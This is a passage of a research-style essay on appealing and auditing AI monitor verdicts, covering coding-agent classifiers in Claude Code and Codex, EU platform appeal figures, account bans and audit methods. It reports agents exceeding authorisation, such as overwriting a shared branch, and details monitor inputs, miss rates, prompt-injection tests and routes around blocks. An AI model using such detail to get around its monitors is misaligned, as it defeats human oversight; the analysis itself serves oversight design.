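People may give too much weight to whatever they see first. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people product descriptions, then an AI summary of customer reviews and some actual reviews, in either order. The AI summary had more influence when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants also tended to underestimate how much the summary had affected them. For an appeal, this suggests showing reviewers the log entries before any explanation of them.

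A stricter approach is to make the reviewer commit to an answer before seeing the monitor's verdict. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which measures like this reduced over-reliance more dependably than explanations did. It also cites an experiment on psychiatric risk decisions, with 373 participants, in which three such measures failed. People who form a view first can still abandon it later. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their work overall, but about 7% of the time they gave up a correct estimate for the AI's wrong one. They also gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure.

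The company should therefore store the reviewer's answers from before and after the reveal and, if they differ, ask for a reason with a unit number. It could then count how often reviewers change a right answer to the monitor's wrong one.

Unlike participants in these experiments, someone reviewing an appeal already knows that the monitor blocked the deletion. A company with enough cases could mix appealed blocks with actions that the monitor allowed, without telling the reviewer which are which. A company with fewer cases can at least hide the monitor's rationale and scores until the reviewer has assessed each criterion.

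The monitor's choice of evidence can also reveal its verdict if most of the evidence supports the block. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a remedy for decision-making in general. The system supplies evidence for and against each possibility the person wants to consider, instead of recommending an answer.

The results so far are mixed. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) found that this approach improved accuracy and reduced over-reliance compared with a recommendation, but people became slightly more likely to ignore good evidence. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement, and participants made little use of the evidence. Showing people two complete opposing arguments worked no better in a Google DeepMind study, where they scored 64.9% on the uncertain sentences. They had about twice as much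 text to read as any other group and may have ignored it.

For the backup deletion, the reviewer might first see the proposed command, the deletion rules, unit 38 (the request to free disk space) and unit 3 (the permission the engineer added), with the surrounding messages. The display would also show that the monitor did not receive units 1 to 12. Before opening the monitor's scores and rationale, the reviewer would record whether the engineer permitted this deletion and whether anyone could undo it. This process takes longer than reading a one-line reason, so it suits a disputed block better than the routine approvals that users of coding agents soon tire of giving.

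### How far fact-checking resembles an appeal

The larger experiments on evidence used crowdworkers, who had no stake in the outcome and no authority to change a rule. A reviewer on duty may know the engineer, understand the server and fear being blamed for a bad deletion. That fear could make the reviewer defer to the monitor more than a crowdworker would.

A fact-check also has a reference answer that people can look up, whereas a reviewer may have to decide whether "old backups can go" covers a particular directory. Quoting more of the log won't settle that if the engineer and the rule-writers meant different things. The AI systems were also weaker than current ones. The Google DeepMind fact-checker used Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Warren and colleagues used an open model with 14 billion parameters. If a stronger monitor makes fewer mistakes that people can spot, hiding its verdict will help less.

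An operator could run its own test using the design from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). In that study, 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 actions proposed by an agent, with 20 people using each of four displays. Two displays contained the same facts, arranged by time in one and by their combined consequences in the other, so comparing them isolates the effect of the layout. To study appeals, the operator could use old disputes whose right answers it has since established, and show the monitor's verdict to only half of the reviewers.

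## How an agent or its operator challenges a blocked action

In Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a blocked command goes back to the agent first, and a person may never look at it. Both tools let an AI monitor decide on actions that used to need the user's permission. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) dates the launch of Anthropic's version, auto mode, to 24 March, and OpenAI released its version, Auto-review, about a month later. If either monitor blocked the backup deletion, the engineer would have ways to get the command through, though none is quite an appeal.

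### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. But users who read every prompt might also accept most of them, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject only 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. That suggests people do read plans, though a plan also contains more to disagree with.

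Careful engineers seem to have the same problem. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than the others.

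In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that compared auto mode with human approvers. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task in a test environment and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

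The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so they were probably less careful than an engineer working on his company's server. The comparison also used only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones auto mode would have blocked. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode beats constant prompting but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

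Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence, because the users chose the mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer who leaves auto mode and checks each action himself when he works on production systems, where a mistake does the most damage. If many people do that, the manual sessions will look worse regardless of how good the approvals are.

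### The deletion in auto mode

Claude Code automatically allows file reads and most edits inside the project, so most of what an agent does never reaches the monitor, which Anthropic calls a classifier. A shell command that deletes a directory of backups does reach it, and the default rules block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first it answers only yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it would block, a second stage gets the same material and reasons about it before answering. Anthropic measured the effect on three sets of actions in its launch tests:

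| Actions | Error | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real ones from Anthropic employees' sessions | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real ones that went beyond what the user had authorised | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage effectively reviews the same evidence again. Of the actions that the first stage stopped, it releases about 95% of the harmless ones, but also about a ninth of the overreaching ones. A company that handles complaints by having its monitor review the same evidence again might well see a similar tradeoff.

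The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. If 10 in 10,000 actions were harmful, about five in six blocks would be mistaken at these error rates, similar to the invented monitor at the start.

The material the classifier receives matters most to the engineer. The classifier gets the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands other than simple lookups. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and the results of its commands. The classifier would therefore receive unit 3, where the engineer gave his permission, and unit 41, the deletion command. It would not receive the directory listing in unit 40, so the name "2026-q1" would be its only sign of how old the files were.

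Unit 3 might not be enough. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a user who wants to clear a block has to name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. The engineer had permitted deleting backups more than ninety days old but hadn't named this directory. Anthropic also warns that a restriction stated in conversation can be lost when the tool condenses a long session, and presumably a permission like his can be too.

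After a block, Claude Code returns the denial to the agent and instructs it to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. The September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that most sessions showed only "Blocked by classifier" as the reason, because the classifier scored severity instead of writing an explanation. The October version describes a label, such as "[Production Deploy]", that names the matched rule, and the user can look up the rule's full wording. With that label, the engineer would know which rule to dispute, but not whether the classifier had received unit 3.

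The operator can open a list of recent denials and mark the blocked deletion for retry, and Claude Code then tells the agent it may try again. He can also write "permanently delete backups/2026-q1" in his next message. Anthropic has hard block rules, which no permission can override, and soft ones, which an explicit request for the exact action overrides. The hard rules mainly cover sending data outside, so a specific request should normally clear the block on the deletion.

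Claude Code also counts blocks. At launch, the agent stopped after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session and brought in the user, or ended the run if there was no user to ask. By November 2026, reaching either limit paused auto mode and brought back manual prompts. A run without a user now skips the blocked action and continues past the limit. If the engineer's agent were working overnight, it would leave the backups in place and finish the rest of the job.

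### The deletion in Auto-review

Codex runs its agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. Auto-review covers only requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied 7. After 4 of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user.

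If the backups are in a folder that the agent may write to, the deletion command runs without review, so the engineer and his colleague have no verdict to challenge. Otherwise, the agent has to ask before deleting them.

Auto-review is a second Codex agent that receives the user's messages, the first agent's visible updates, relevant commands with their results, and the exact request. It doesn't receive the first agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, although OpenAI's *Auto-review* notes that it rarely does. It could therefore read the listing in unit 40, or list the directory again and check the dates.

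When a request is denied, Codex sends the agent a written rationale. The agent must not use a workaround to reach the same outcome. It may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent after 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, within one turn (the agent's work on a single user request). Codex reports timeouts separately from denials, with a note that a timeout isn't proof of danger.

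The engineer can then use the "/approve" command to pick the deletion from up to ten recent denials. This permits one retry of that exact action in the same context, and a similar command would need its own approval. The retry goes back through Auto-review with a marker showing that the user approved it. Auto-review can still deny the retry if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. It would probably approve the deletion here, since Trębacz and colleagues say it approves nominally risky actions that the user has explicitly requested.

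OpenAI's error figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's. In a test on real traffic, OpenAI's Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved themselves. The other 0.9% are not all false positives, because users tired of approving requests will have approved some they shouldn't have. Auto-review caught 90.3% of overreaching actions and Anthropic's auto mode caught 83%, but OpenAI tested on synthetic cases and Anthropic on real ones.

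### Whether the monitor should read the agent's account

Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the classifier's input because a persuasive agent could cause a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also removes command results because they may contain hostile text from a file or web page. When Anthropic put both back, the classifier did worse on the overreach cases. A version that read only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

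This supports Anthropic's design less firmly than it might seem to, because the test restored the agent's words and the command results together and so can't show which caused the harm. Command results are often the best evidence available. Anthropic acknowledges that if an agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. The same problem applies to the ages of the backups.

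In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged consent. For example, it accepted a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the history of a shared branch. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as covering later actions. The classifier made these mistakes by reading too much into the user's ambiguous words. The agent's account can't have caused them, because the classifier never received it.

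I expect the agent's account would make that error worse. An overeager agent may sincerely believe that "clean up the PR" gave it permission, and it would say so.

 

That counts against OpenAI's choice to include the agent's visible updates, at least when the dispute is about what a permission covers. But OpenAI's reviewer is better placed to settle a question of fact, such as the date of the newest file, because it can read the file listing.

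Both companies also keep the agent's hidden reasoning out of this decision. This step therefore misses cases where the reasoning would reveal a bad intention behind a harmless-looking command, and both companies leave those cases to separate monitoring.

Since the launch, Anthropic has given the classifier more facts without giving it the agent's account. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and reports the result to the classifier. It also checks whether code is about to go to a public or a private destination. Anthropic made changes of this kind after the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. An operator can also add facts with a small program that attaches a note to a command's result. The engineer's company could use one to report the date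 of the newest file in any directory that an agent wants to delete.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents against hostile instructions hidden in the content they read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no monitor, so most of the difference probably comes from the agents rather than the monitors. The comparison therefore doesn't settle which monitor design is better.

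### Retrying, rerouting, overriding and appealing

An agent or operator can respond to a block in four ways, but only an appeal is a request for someone to decide whether the verdict was wrong.

| Response | What it assumes | Who decides | The backup deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | The answer may differ next time | The same monitor | The agent proposes the same command again |
| Safer route | The block may be right | The same monitor, if the new action needs review | The agent moves the backups to cheaper storage |
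| Override | The operator may accept the risk | The operator, within the company's limits | The engineer approves one attempt |
| Appeal | The verdict was wrong | A reviewer | The engineer cites unit 3 and asks for a reversal |

False positives are tolerable when the agent can find a safer route. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of its denials, and Anthropic says a false positive usually leads to a single retry. These alternatives also hide the monitor's mistakes. In OpenAI's snapshot, 4 of the 7 denials ended with the agent doing something else, so nobody had to decide whether the original action was acceptable.

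It can be hard to tell a safer route from a workaround. Deleting the backups with a different command is a workaround, but moving them to other storage could be either, depending on whether the monitor blocked the deletion because the files would be lost or because they shouldn't be touched at all. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests. They recommend that tools let users reject a single action without rejecting the whole approach. A monitor's denial should likewise specify whether it applies to the single action or the whole approach.

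An override is quick, but it records only that the engineer was willing to go ahead. He may be as inattentive as the people who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. But blocks are much rarer than approval prompts. Vorwerck reports that one team at the software company Gusto found a denial in roughly 10% of its sessions, so an engineer there might give each denial more thought than he gives an approval prompt after seeing dozens that day.

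The engineer can also avoid the monitor. Anthropic lets users leave auto mode or run a command themselves, even where a hard rule applies. He could quickly type the deletion himself, but then his company would never learn that the monitor had missed his message.

Codex returns an approved retry to Auto-review, and Claude Code invites false-positive reports through a feedback command, but neither tool sends a disputed block to an independent reviewer. OpenAI (2026) describes an internal process closer to independent review, in which an AI system examines logs of requests, approvals and results and passes its analysis to the security team. But that process starts from an alert that an agent did something suspicious, so a wrongly blocked command wouldn't trigger it.

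### An appeal against the block

A company could add an appeal process to either tool without building much else if it keeps a verdict record for each block. Both the agent and the engineer should be able to file an appeal, but the agent should submit only a pointer, such as "unit 3", which the company's software would use to fetch the original message from the log. The agent's knowledge of the session would then help the reviewer find the relevant message, without the reviewer seeing the agent's opinion of what the engineer meant.

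The pointer to a claimed permission has to lead to a person with authority over the files. When one agent delegates work to another, the first agent's instruction replaces a user's message, so the work can look fully authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task at the point of delegation. A reviewer should also trace any claimed permission back to whoever gave it.

New evidence would mean material that the reviewer can check and that the monitor either didn't receive or clearly misread. Unit 3 qualifies because the sample record lists it among the messages cut for length, but a better-worded argument about the same messages doesn't. If the engineer writes "yes, delete it" after the block, he authorises the deletion from then on, but he doesn't show that the verdict was wrong when the monitor gave it. Either unit 3 or the engineer's later approval should let the command run, but only unit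 3 should count as a reversal. Otherwise the company will confuse changes of mind with monitor errors.

A program can first confirm that unit 3 exists and that the engineer wrote it. If the action is easy to undo, the company might then let the monitor decide again with the message included. A permanent deletion should go to the duty reviewer, who must not be the engineer with the stalled task. The reviewer has to judge whether "backups more than ninety days old" covers this directory, which is the kind of question that auto mode tends to get wrong.

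Whether the block should hold in the meantime depends on the cost of waiting. Let $q$ be the chance that the block is right, $L$ the loss from wrongly releasing the action, and $D$ the cost of delaying a harmless one. Holding the block is cheaper on average when

$$qL>(1-q)D$$

If one block in six is right, blocking is worthwhile only when $L$ is more than five times $D$. Losing the only copy of a backup is easily that much worse than an hour's wait. If the disk is about to fill up and stop the payroll system, $D$ is far larger, and the reviewer could let the agent move the backups elsewhere until there is a decision, which frees the space and keeps the files.

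The company also needs to limit repeated appeals. Suppose a dangerous action had a 17% chance of getting through on each attempt, and the attempts were independent. Three attempts would then give it a 43% chance. Real attempts at the same action are less independent, but an agent that can keep asking still has an advantage. One appeal per action is a sensible default, with another only if there is new evidence. A pending appeal shouldn't count towards the limit on blocks, since appealing is what the company wants a blocked agent to do.

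The existing limits can help find blocks that should have been appealed but weren't. If false positives were independent, a monitor with a 0.4% false positive rate would block three harmless actions in a row about once in 16 million times. Three consecutive blocks therefore almost always have a common cause, which may be an agent that keeps retrying or a monitor that lacks some fact. Anthropic's documentation says that repeated blocks usually mean missing context, so the reviewer should check for that before blaming the agent.

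At the same error rate, an agent in a long session would collect 20 mistaken blocks over 5,000 harmless actions, enough to reach auto mode's session limit. Codex's limit is 10 blocks in the last 50 reviews, so it would not penalise an agent merely for working a long time.

What the company changes after a reversal should depend on why the monitor was wrong. In this case the software had cut unit 3 from the log, so the remedy is to keep every message in which a user grants or restricts permission. A standing rule that allows deletions in the backup folder would let the next engineer's command through, but it would also let an agent delete last night's backup.

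People already write standing permissions too freely. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule to pre-approve shell commands, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may only be fatigued. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Policies written by the participants blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model.

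A single reversal should therefore be added to a set of test cases, and the rules should stay as they are. If several reversals result from the same bad rule, whoever maintains the rules can draft a new version and test it on the stored cases, including blocks that reviewers upheld. Anthropic tried to correct its classifier's errors about consent by rewriting the instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A rule rewritten to suit the engineer could easily have the same problem and allow a deletion that nobody had permitted.

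## Appeals by account holders, affected people and outside auditors

The engineer works for the company that runs the agent, so he can approve the deletion himself or take unit 3 to the duty reviewer. A freelancer whose AI provider suspends his account can't do either, and the colleague who lost her measurements may not know that a monitor judged anything. Social media companies have dealt with complaints from outsiders like these for years, and the European Union now requires them to publish figures on those complaints.

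### Appealing to a platform in the EU

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services such as social networks and marketplaces, covers moderation, including removing or restricting posts and suspending accounts. Under Article 17, the company must send the user a statement of reasons that gives the facts it relied on, the law or company rule it applied, its use of automated tools and the ways to appeal. Under Article 20, a platform must keep a free internal complaints system open for at least six months after a decision, and it may not use software alone to decide complaints.

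Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets users take disputes to certified bodies outside the company. According to the Bulgarian Communications Regulation Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act*, these bodies guarantee human review. Platforms must engage with them in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions.

People who reported a post can also challenge the platform's decision to leave it up under Articles 20 and 21 of the DSA. This gives people harmed by a false negative a way to appeal, which the GDPR's right to contest a decision mostly does not.

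In October 2025, the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or attach evidence (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026). Meta has promised to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. On 30 November 2026, the Commission announced that these commitments are now binding and that Meta has four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

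*Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) gives the example of a person who attaches a document to their appeal to prove that a Facebook page belongs to them. Such a file is harder to check than the engineer's message, which is already in the company's own log. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the campaign group Repro Uncensored, told Ströbele Romero that Meta should explain who will examine the evidence and how much of that work it will automate.

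### How often appeals succeed, and what happens next

Users had appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems by February 2026, and the platforms had reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions were based on a platform's own terms rather than on a report of illegal content. An appeal therefore usually disputes how a company applied its own rules.

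The outside bodies handle far fewer cases but publish more detail. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 24,000 disputes that the centre received between April 2025 and March 2026, about half of which were eligible. For each eligible dispute, the centre asks the platform for the content, and the centre's staff decide whether the platform followed its own policies. Decisions took 65 days on average.

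| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A removed post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| A post left up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| A suspended account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Overall, the centre overturned 59% of the decisions it could review. In another 7,378 cases the platform never sent the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. Including these defaults, users won 88% of decisions, but in the default cases nobody had examined whether the platform was wrong.

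Suspended users fared worst. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended accounts. Appeals Centre Europe reports that platforms sometimes say they cannot find the post, or send something of little use, such as the user's profile text. A company that stored a verdict record with each suspension could send that record even when it could not find the post.

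The 63% for posts left up doesn't measure what share of all the posts platforms leave up should come down. Roughly half of those reviewed cases came from three organisations that specialise in hate speech and presumably know which posts break the rules. Platforms do overlook many such posts.

Winning an appeal often changes nothing. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin where two of them work. TikTok's final treatment of the content matched the body's recommendation about 90% of the time, and Meta's about 13%. These figures overstate compliance because they include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform. Complainants got what they wanted 69% of the time at TikTok and less than 7% at Meta. Appeals Centre Europe made more than 1,000 decisions for the three hate-speech organisations and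 knows of only a handful that platforms acted on.

User Rights also resolves some disputes early by sending the user's explanation to the platform first. In 35.8% of completed cases, the platform changed its decision without a ruling. The rate was over 50% at one platform and around 2% at another, so the procedure works only if someone at the platform reads the explanation.

The cost of filing may matter too. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, count eleven certified bodies, all free to users, with platforms paying the fees regardless of who wins. They contrast this with a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, in which rulings were binding and complainants paid a fee that was refunded only if they won. There, outside dispute settlement made a platform's decisions more accurate. Sullivan and colleagues,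 who write from an industry partnership, argue that free filing rewards quantity over quality. The large share of ineligible disputes fits their worry, but a 59% overturn rate doesn't suggest that most eligible disputes lack merit.

The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, lists five problem areas: fees, eligibility, the exchange of case information, telling users that dispute settlement bodies exist, and carrying out their decisions.

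### Account bans at AI companies

The freelancer may not have these rights, because Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, and most conversations with a chatbot are private. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large online search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), but that is a different category from an online platform. The freelancer may have to rely on the GDPR, as the Uber drivers did, or on whatever appeal the AI company offers.

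Anthropic publishes totals for its bans. The table combines the figures for January to June 2026 in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* with those it gave for the previous six months. The last three rows are calculated from the rounded totals.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
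| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Share of bans overturned | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold, the share of users who appealed hardly changed, and appeals became about three times as likely to succeed. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, or its reviewers may have become better at finding mistakes. Some appeals also concern bans from an earlier period or were still undecided when the period ended. It's impossible to separate these explanations using the totals alone, because Anthropic doesn't break the totals down by reason for the ban.

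Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated violations of its usage policy, accounts created in unsupported locations and breaches of its terms of service as grounds for a ban. Appeals on these grounds need different evidence, since someone banned over location could send proof of address, while someone banned for a conversation needs to know which conversation it was. Anthropic tells users that its Safeguards team can investigate further, which suggests that people are involved in appeals but doesn't promise that a person decides each one.

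OpenAI monitors its services with automated tools and human review, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US child-safety hotline and 620 government requests for user data other than content, but these figures don't measure how often OpenAI suspends the wrong person.

One mistake can affect many accounts at once. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a reply describes a mass suspension on 5 July 2026 that OpenAI's status updates listed as resolved. The reply suggests that one user's appeal may have gone through before the wider fix, and that an account still suspended probably needs individual review. A company that finds a common cause should therefore reopen the appeals it has already rejected, since users who have been rejected have little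 reason to appeal again.

### A reversal rate is not an error rate

The 30% for platforms' internal appeals, the 59% at the Appeals Centre and the 10.6% at Anthropic cover only the cases that somebody chose to appeal, so we can't conclude from them that Anthropic makes the fewest mistakes.

Suppose a monitor blocks 10,000 actions. The people affected appeal 200 of the blocks, and reviewers reverse 80. Reviewers have then reversed 40% of the appealed blocks, but the known errors are only 0.8% of all blocks. The true error rate could be much higher, because nobody has reviewed the other 9,800. Some people didn't appeal because they knew the block was right, while others never found the appeal form or gave up.

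The operator can fill the gap by drawing a random sample of unappealed blocks and having reviewers judge them as if someone had appealed. If 3% of the sample are wrong, the best estimate for all the blocks is

$$\frac{R+(N-A)e}{N}=\frac{80+9800\times 0.03}{10000}\approx 3.7\%$$

where $N$ is the number of blocks, $A$ the number appealed, $R$ the number reversed and $e$ the error rate in the sample. On this estimate, about 294 people with a mistaken block never appealed, compared with 80 who appealed and won. (This monitor is much better than the one in the first example.)

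If the 3% comes from 15 mistakes in 500 cases, the 95% interval for the overall error rate runs from about 2.6% to 5.6%, and a larger sample would narrow it. The estimate also assumes that reviewers decided all 200 appeals correctly. The formula would count a default decision for the user as a reversal, even though a default isn't evidence of an error, so the operator should leave defaults out of $R$ and examine those cases separately.

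A reversal rate can rise when an appeals system gets worse. Suppose 200 people appeal and reviewers reverse 80 of their blocks, a rate of 40%. If the company then hides the appeal form, and only the 100 people with the strongest cases find it, reviewers might reverse 60 blocks. The rate rises to 60%, although the monitor has made the same mistakes and reviewers have corrected 20 fewer of them.

Most of Anthropic's mistaken bans could easily be among those never appealed. If 1% of the roughly 11 million accounts without an appeal were banned by mistake, that would be 110,000 accounts, more than twice the number reinstated. The 1% is hypothetical, and the real share may be far lower, since many banned accounts presumably belong to spammers who open new ones instead of appealing. A random audit of a few thousand bans would give a better estimate of that share than any number of appeals.

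### People harmed by an action the monitor allowed

The colleague sees only that her folder is missing and may blame a disk fault or her own carelessness, whereas a person who reports a hateful post has at least seen the post. The company has records of the deletion and the approval but no particular reason to send them to her or tell her where to complain.

Even people who can see the harm may be able to challenge only the last company involved. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026) opened a free service in September for disputes about illegal content on social media, including deepfakes. Somebody who appears in a deepfake can use the service to challenge the social network that left the picture up. The AI company whose monitor allowed a user to make the picture is not part of that dispute, and the victim may not know which company it was.

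The organisations working against hate speech look for cases on behalf of people who would never file them, and submit enough to expose a pattern. A staff representative could provide the same remedy inside the engineer's company by collecting reports of missing files and comparing them with the agents' logs, but the representative would need access to the logs, which the colleague doesn't have.

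A random audit is a poor way to find harmful approvals because they are rare. In the first example, the monitor allowed 9,942 actions, of which 2 were harmful. An auditor who checked 500 of them at random would have about a 10% chance of finding either one. Sampling heavily from the actions that could do the most damage works better. If both harmful approvals were among 300 deletions of whole directories, checking those 300 could find both. The auditor would then have to weight the results before estimating an error rate for all approvals, since deletions are not typical of what agents do.

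### Contestability Bindings

A signed permission can prove that somebody authorised an agent's action without giving people harmed by the action anywhere to complain. *Contestability Bindings for Authorized Agent Actions* (Pinto, 2026) proposes attaching the appeal route to the permission. In Pinto's example, a platform authorises an agent to suspend Alice's account. Every signature is valid, but Alice can't tell where or by when to contest the suspension, or who chose the body that would hear her appeal.

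The proposal adds a signed list of appeal terms. The list gives the body that hears challenges, the address for submissions, who may file, the procedure and the deadline. It also states whether filing a challenge affects the action, for instance by holding it before it runs. The permission contains a fingerprint of the list, like those in a hash chain. If the company later switched to a friendlier body or shortened the deadline, the fingerprint would no longer match.

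A company could still name a forum that has never agreed to hear such cases. Pinto therefore requires the forum's signature before anyone may say that the forum has acknowledged the route. The forum can sign for one action, or for a precisely defined class of actions so that it isn't contacted about every command.

Software checks the binding and reports each property separately. It might report that the terms are intact and the forum has agreed to hear the case, but that the company alone selected the forum. It never reports that a forum is independent, because signatures can't establish independence.

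Two of the requirements deal with people in Alice's position. The company cannot start the countdown to her deadline merely by asserting that it sent a notice. And if an action disables an account or controls access to it, she must be able to reach the appeal terms without relying solely on that account. Anthropic's appeal form illustrates the need for the second requirement, because users can open it only after logging in with the banned account. Anthropic lets people banned under its usage policy log in to export their data, so they may still be able to open the form, but a user who has also lost the login could not.

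The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that one person has submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Pinto, an independent researcher, published it on 29 August 2026 and intends it to become a standard. The IETF has not adopted it, and it expires on 2 March 2027 unless someone updates or replaces it. It leaves hard questions open, including whether Alice is entitled to complain, what remedy she should get and whether the forum's decision has any legal force.

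The company could not have addressed a notice to the colleague, because nobody knew that her measurements were in the directory. When a person can't be identified until after the action, Pinto doesn't automatically count the appeal terms as available. The company could have its software replace the deleted directory with a small file giving the action's number, the forum and the deadline. It could also keep the deleted files until the deadline passes, which is 30 days in Pinto's sample terms. A successful complaint would then get her measurements back, which is worth far more to her than a ruling that the monitor was wrong.

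### Corrections by outside auditors

Auditors and researchers usually challenge a whole set of verdicts, so they need the underlying cases. For example, SWE-bench tests coding agents on real software faults. An agent submits a patch (a proposed change to the code), and automated tests determine whether it fixes the fault. The results go into a public leaderboard.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) suspected that some of SWE-bench's tests were too weak to catch a bad patch. In *UTBoost*, they used a language model to write additional tests and ran them on patches that had already passed. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests and 345 patches that SWE-bench had wrongly counted as correct. On the leaderboard for SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the tasks, correcting these errors affected 40.9% of entries and changed 18 rankings. On the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, another subset, it affected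 24.4% of entries and changed 11 rankings.

The patches that wrongly passed resemble a monitor's false negatives, and an appeals system would probably never have found them. An agent's developers had no reason to complain when its bad patch passed, and their competitors could not detect the error from the scores. Outsiders could find the errors because SWE-bench's maintainers publish the tasks, the code that runs the tests, and the patches and logs that competitors submit. Other people can use the same material to check the correction, which is useful because a test written by a language model can also be wrong.

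Researchers often get much less. The American Society of International Law reports that the European Commission's preliminary findings under the Digital Services Act included failures to give researchers adequate access to public data. A company can't publish its engineers' sessions the way SWE-bench publishes patches, but it can give an auditor confidential access to redacted verdict records, including those for allowed actions, and to the versions of the rules and monitor that produced them. The auditor should choose the sample, because the company could leave out the cases most likely to embarrass it.

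## Whether disclosed criteria get gamed

An auditor who reads a monitor's rules in confidence has no command to get past it, but the engineer and his agent do. A banned user who plans to come back also has a reason to evade the monitor. Companies often say they keep their criteria secret because such people could exploit them. The strength of that reason depends on how easily someone can change what a criterion measures without changing what it is meant to track.

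### A pass mark of 70

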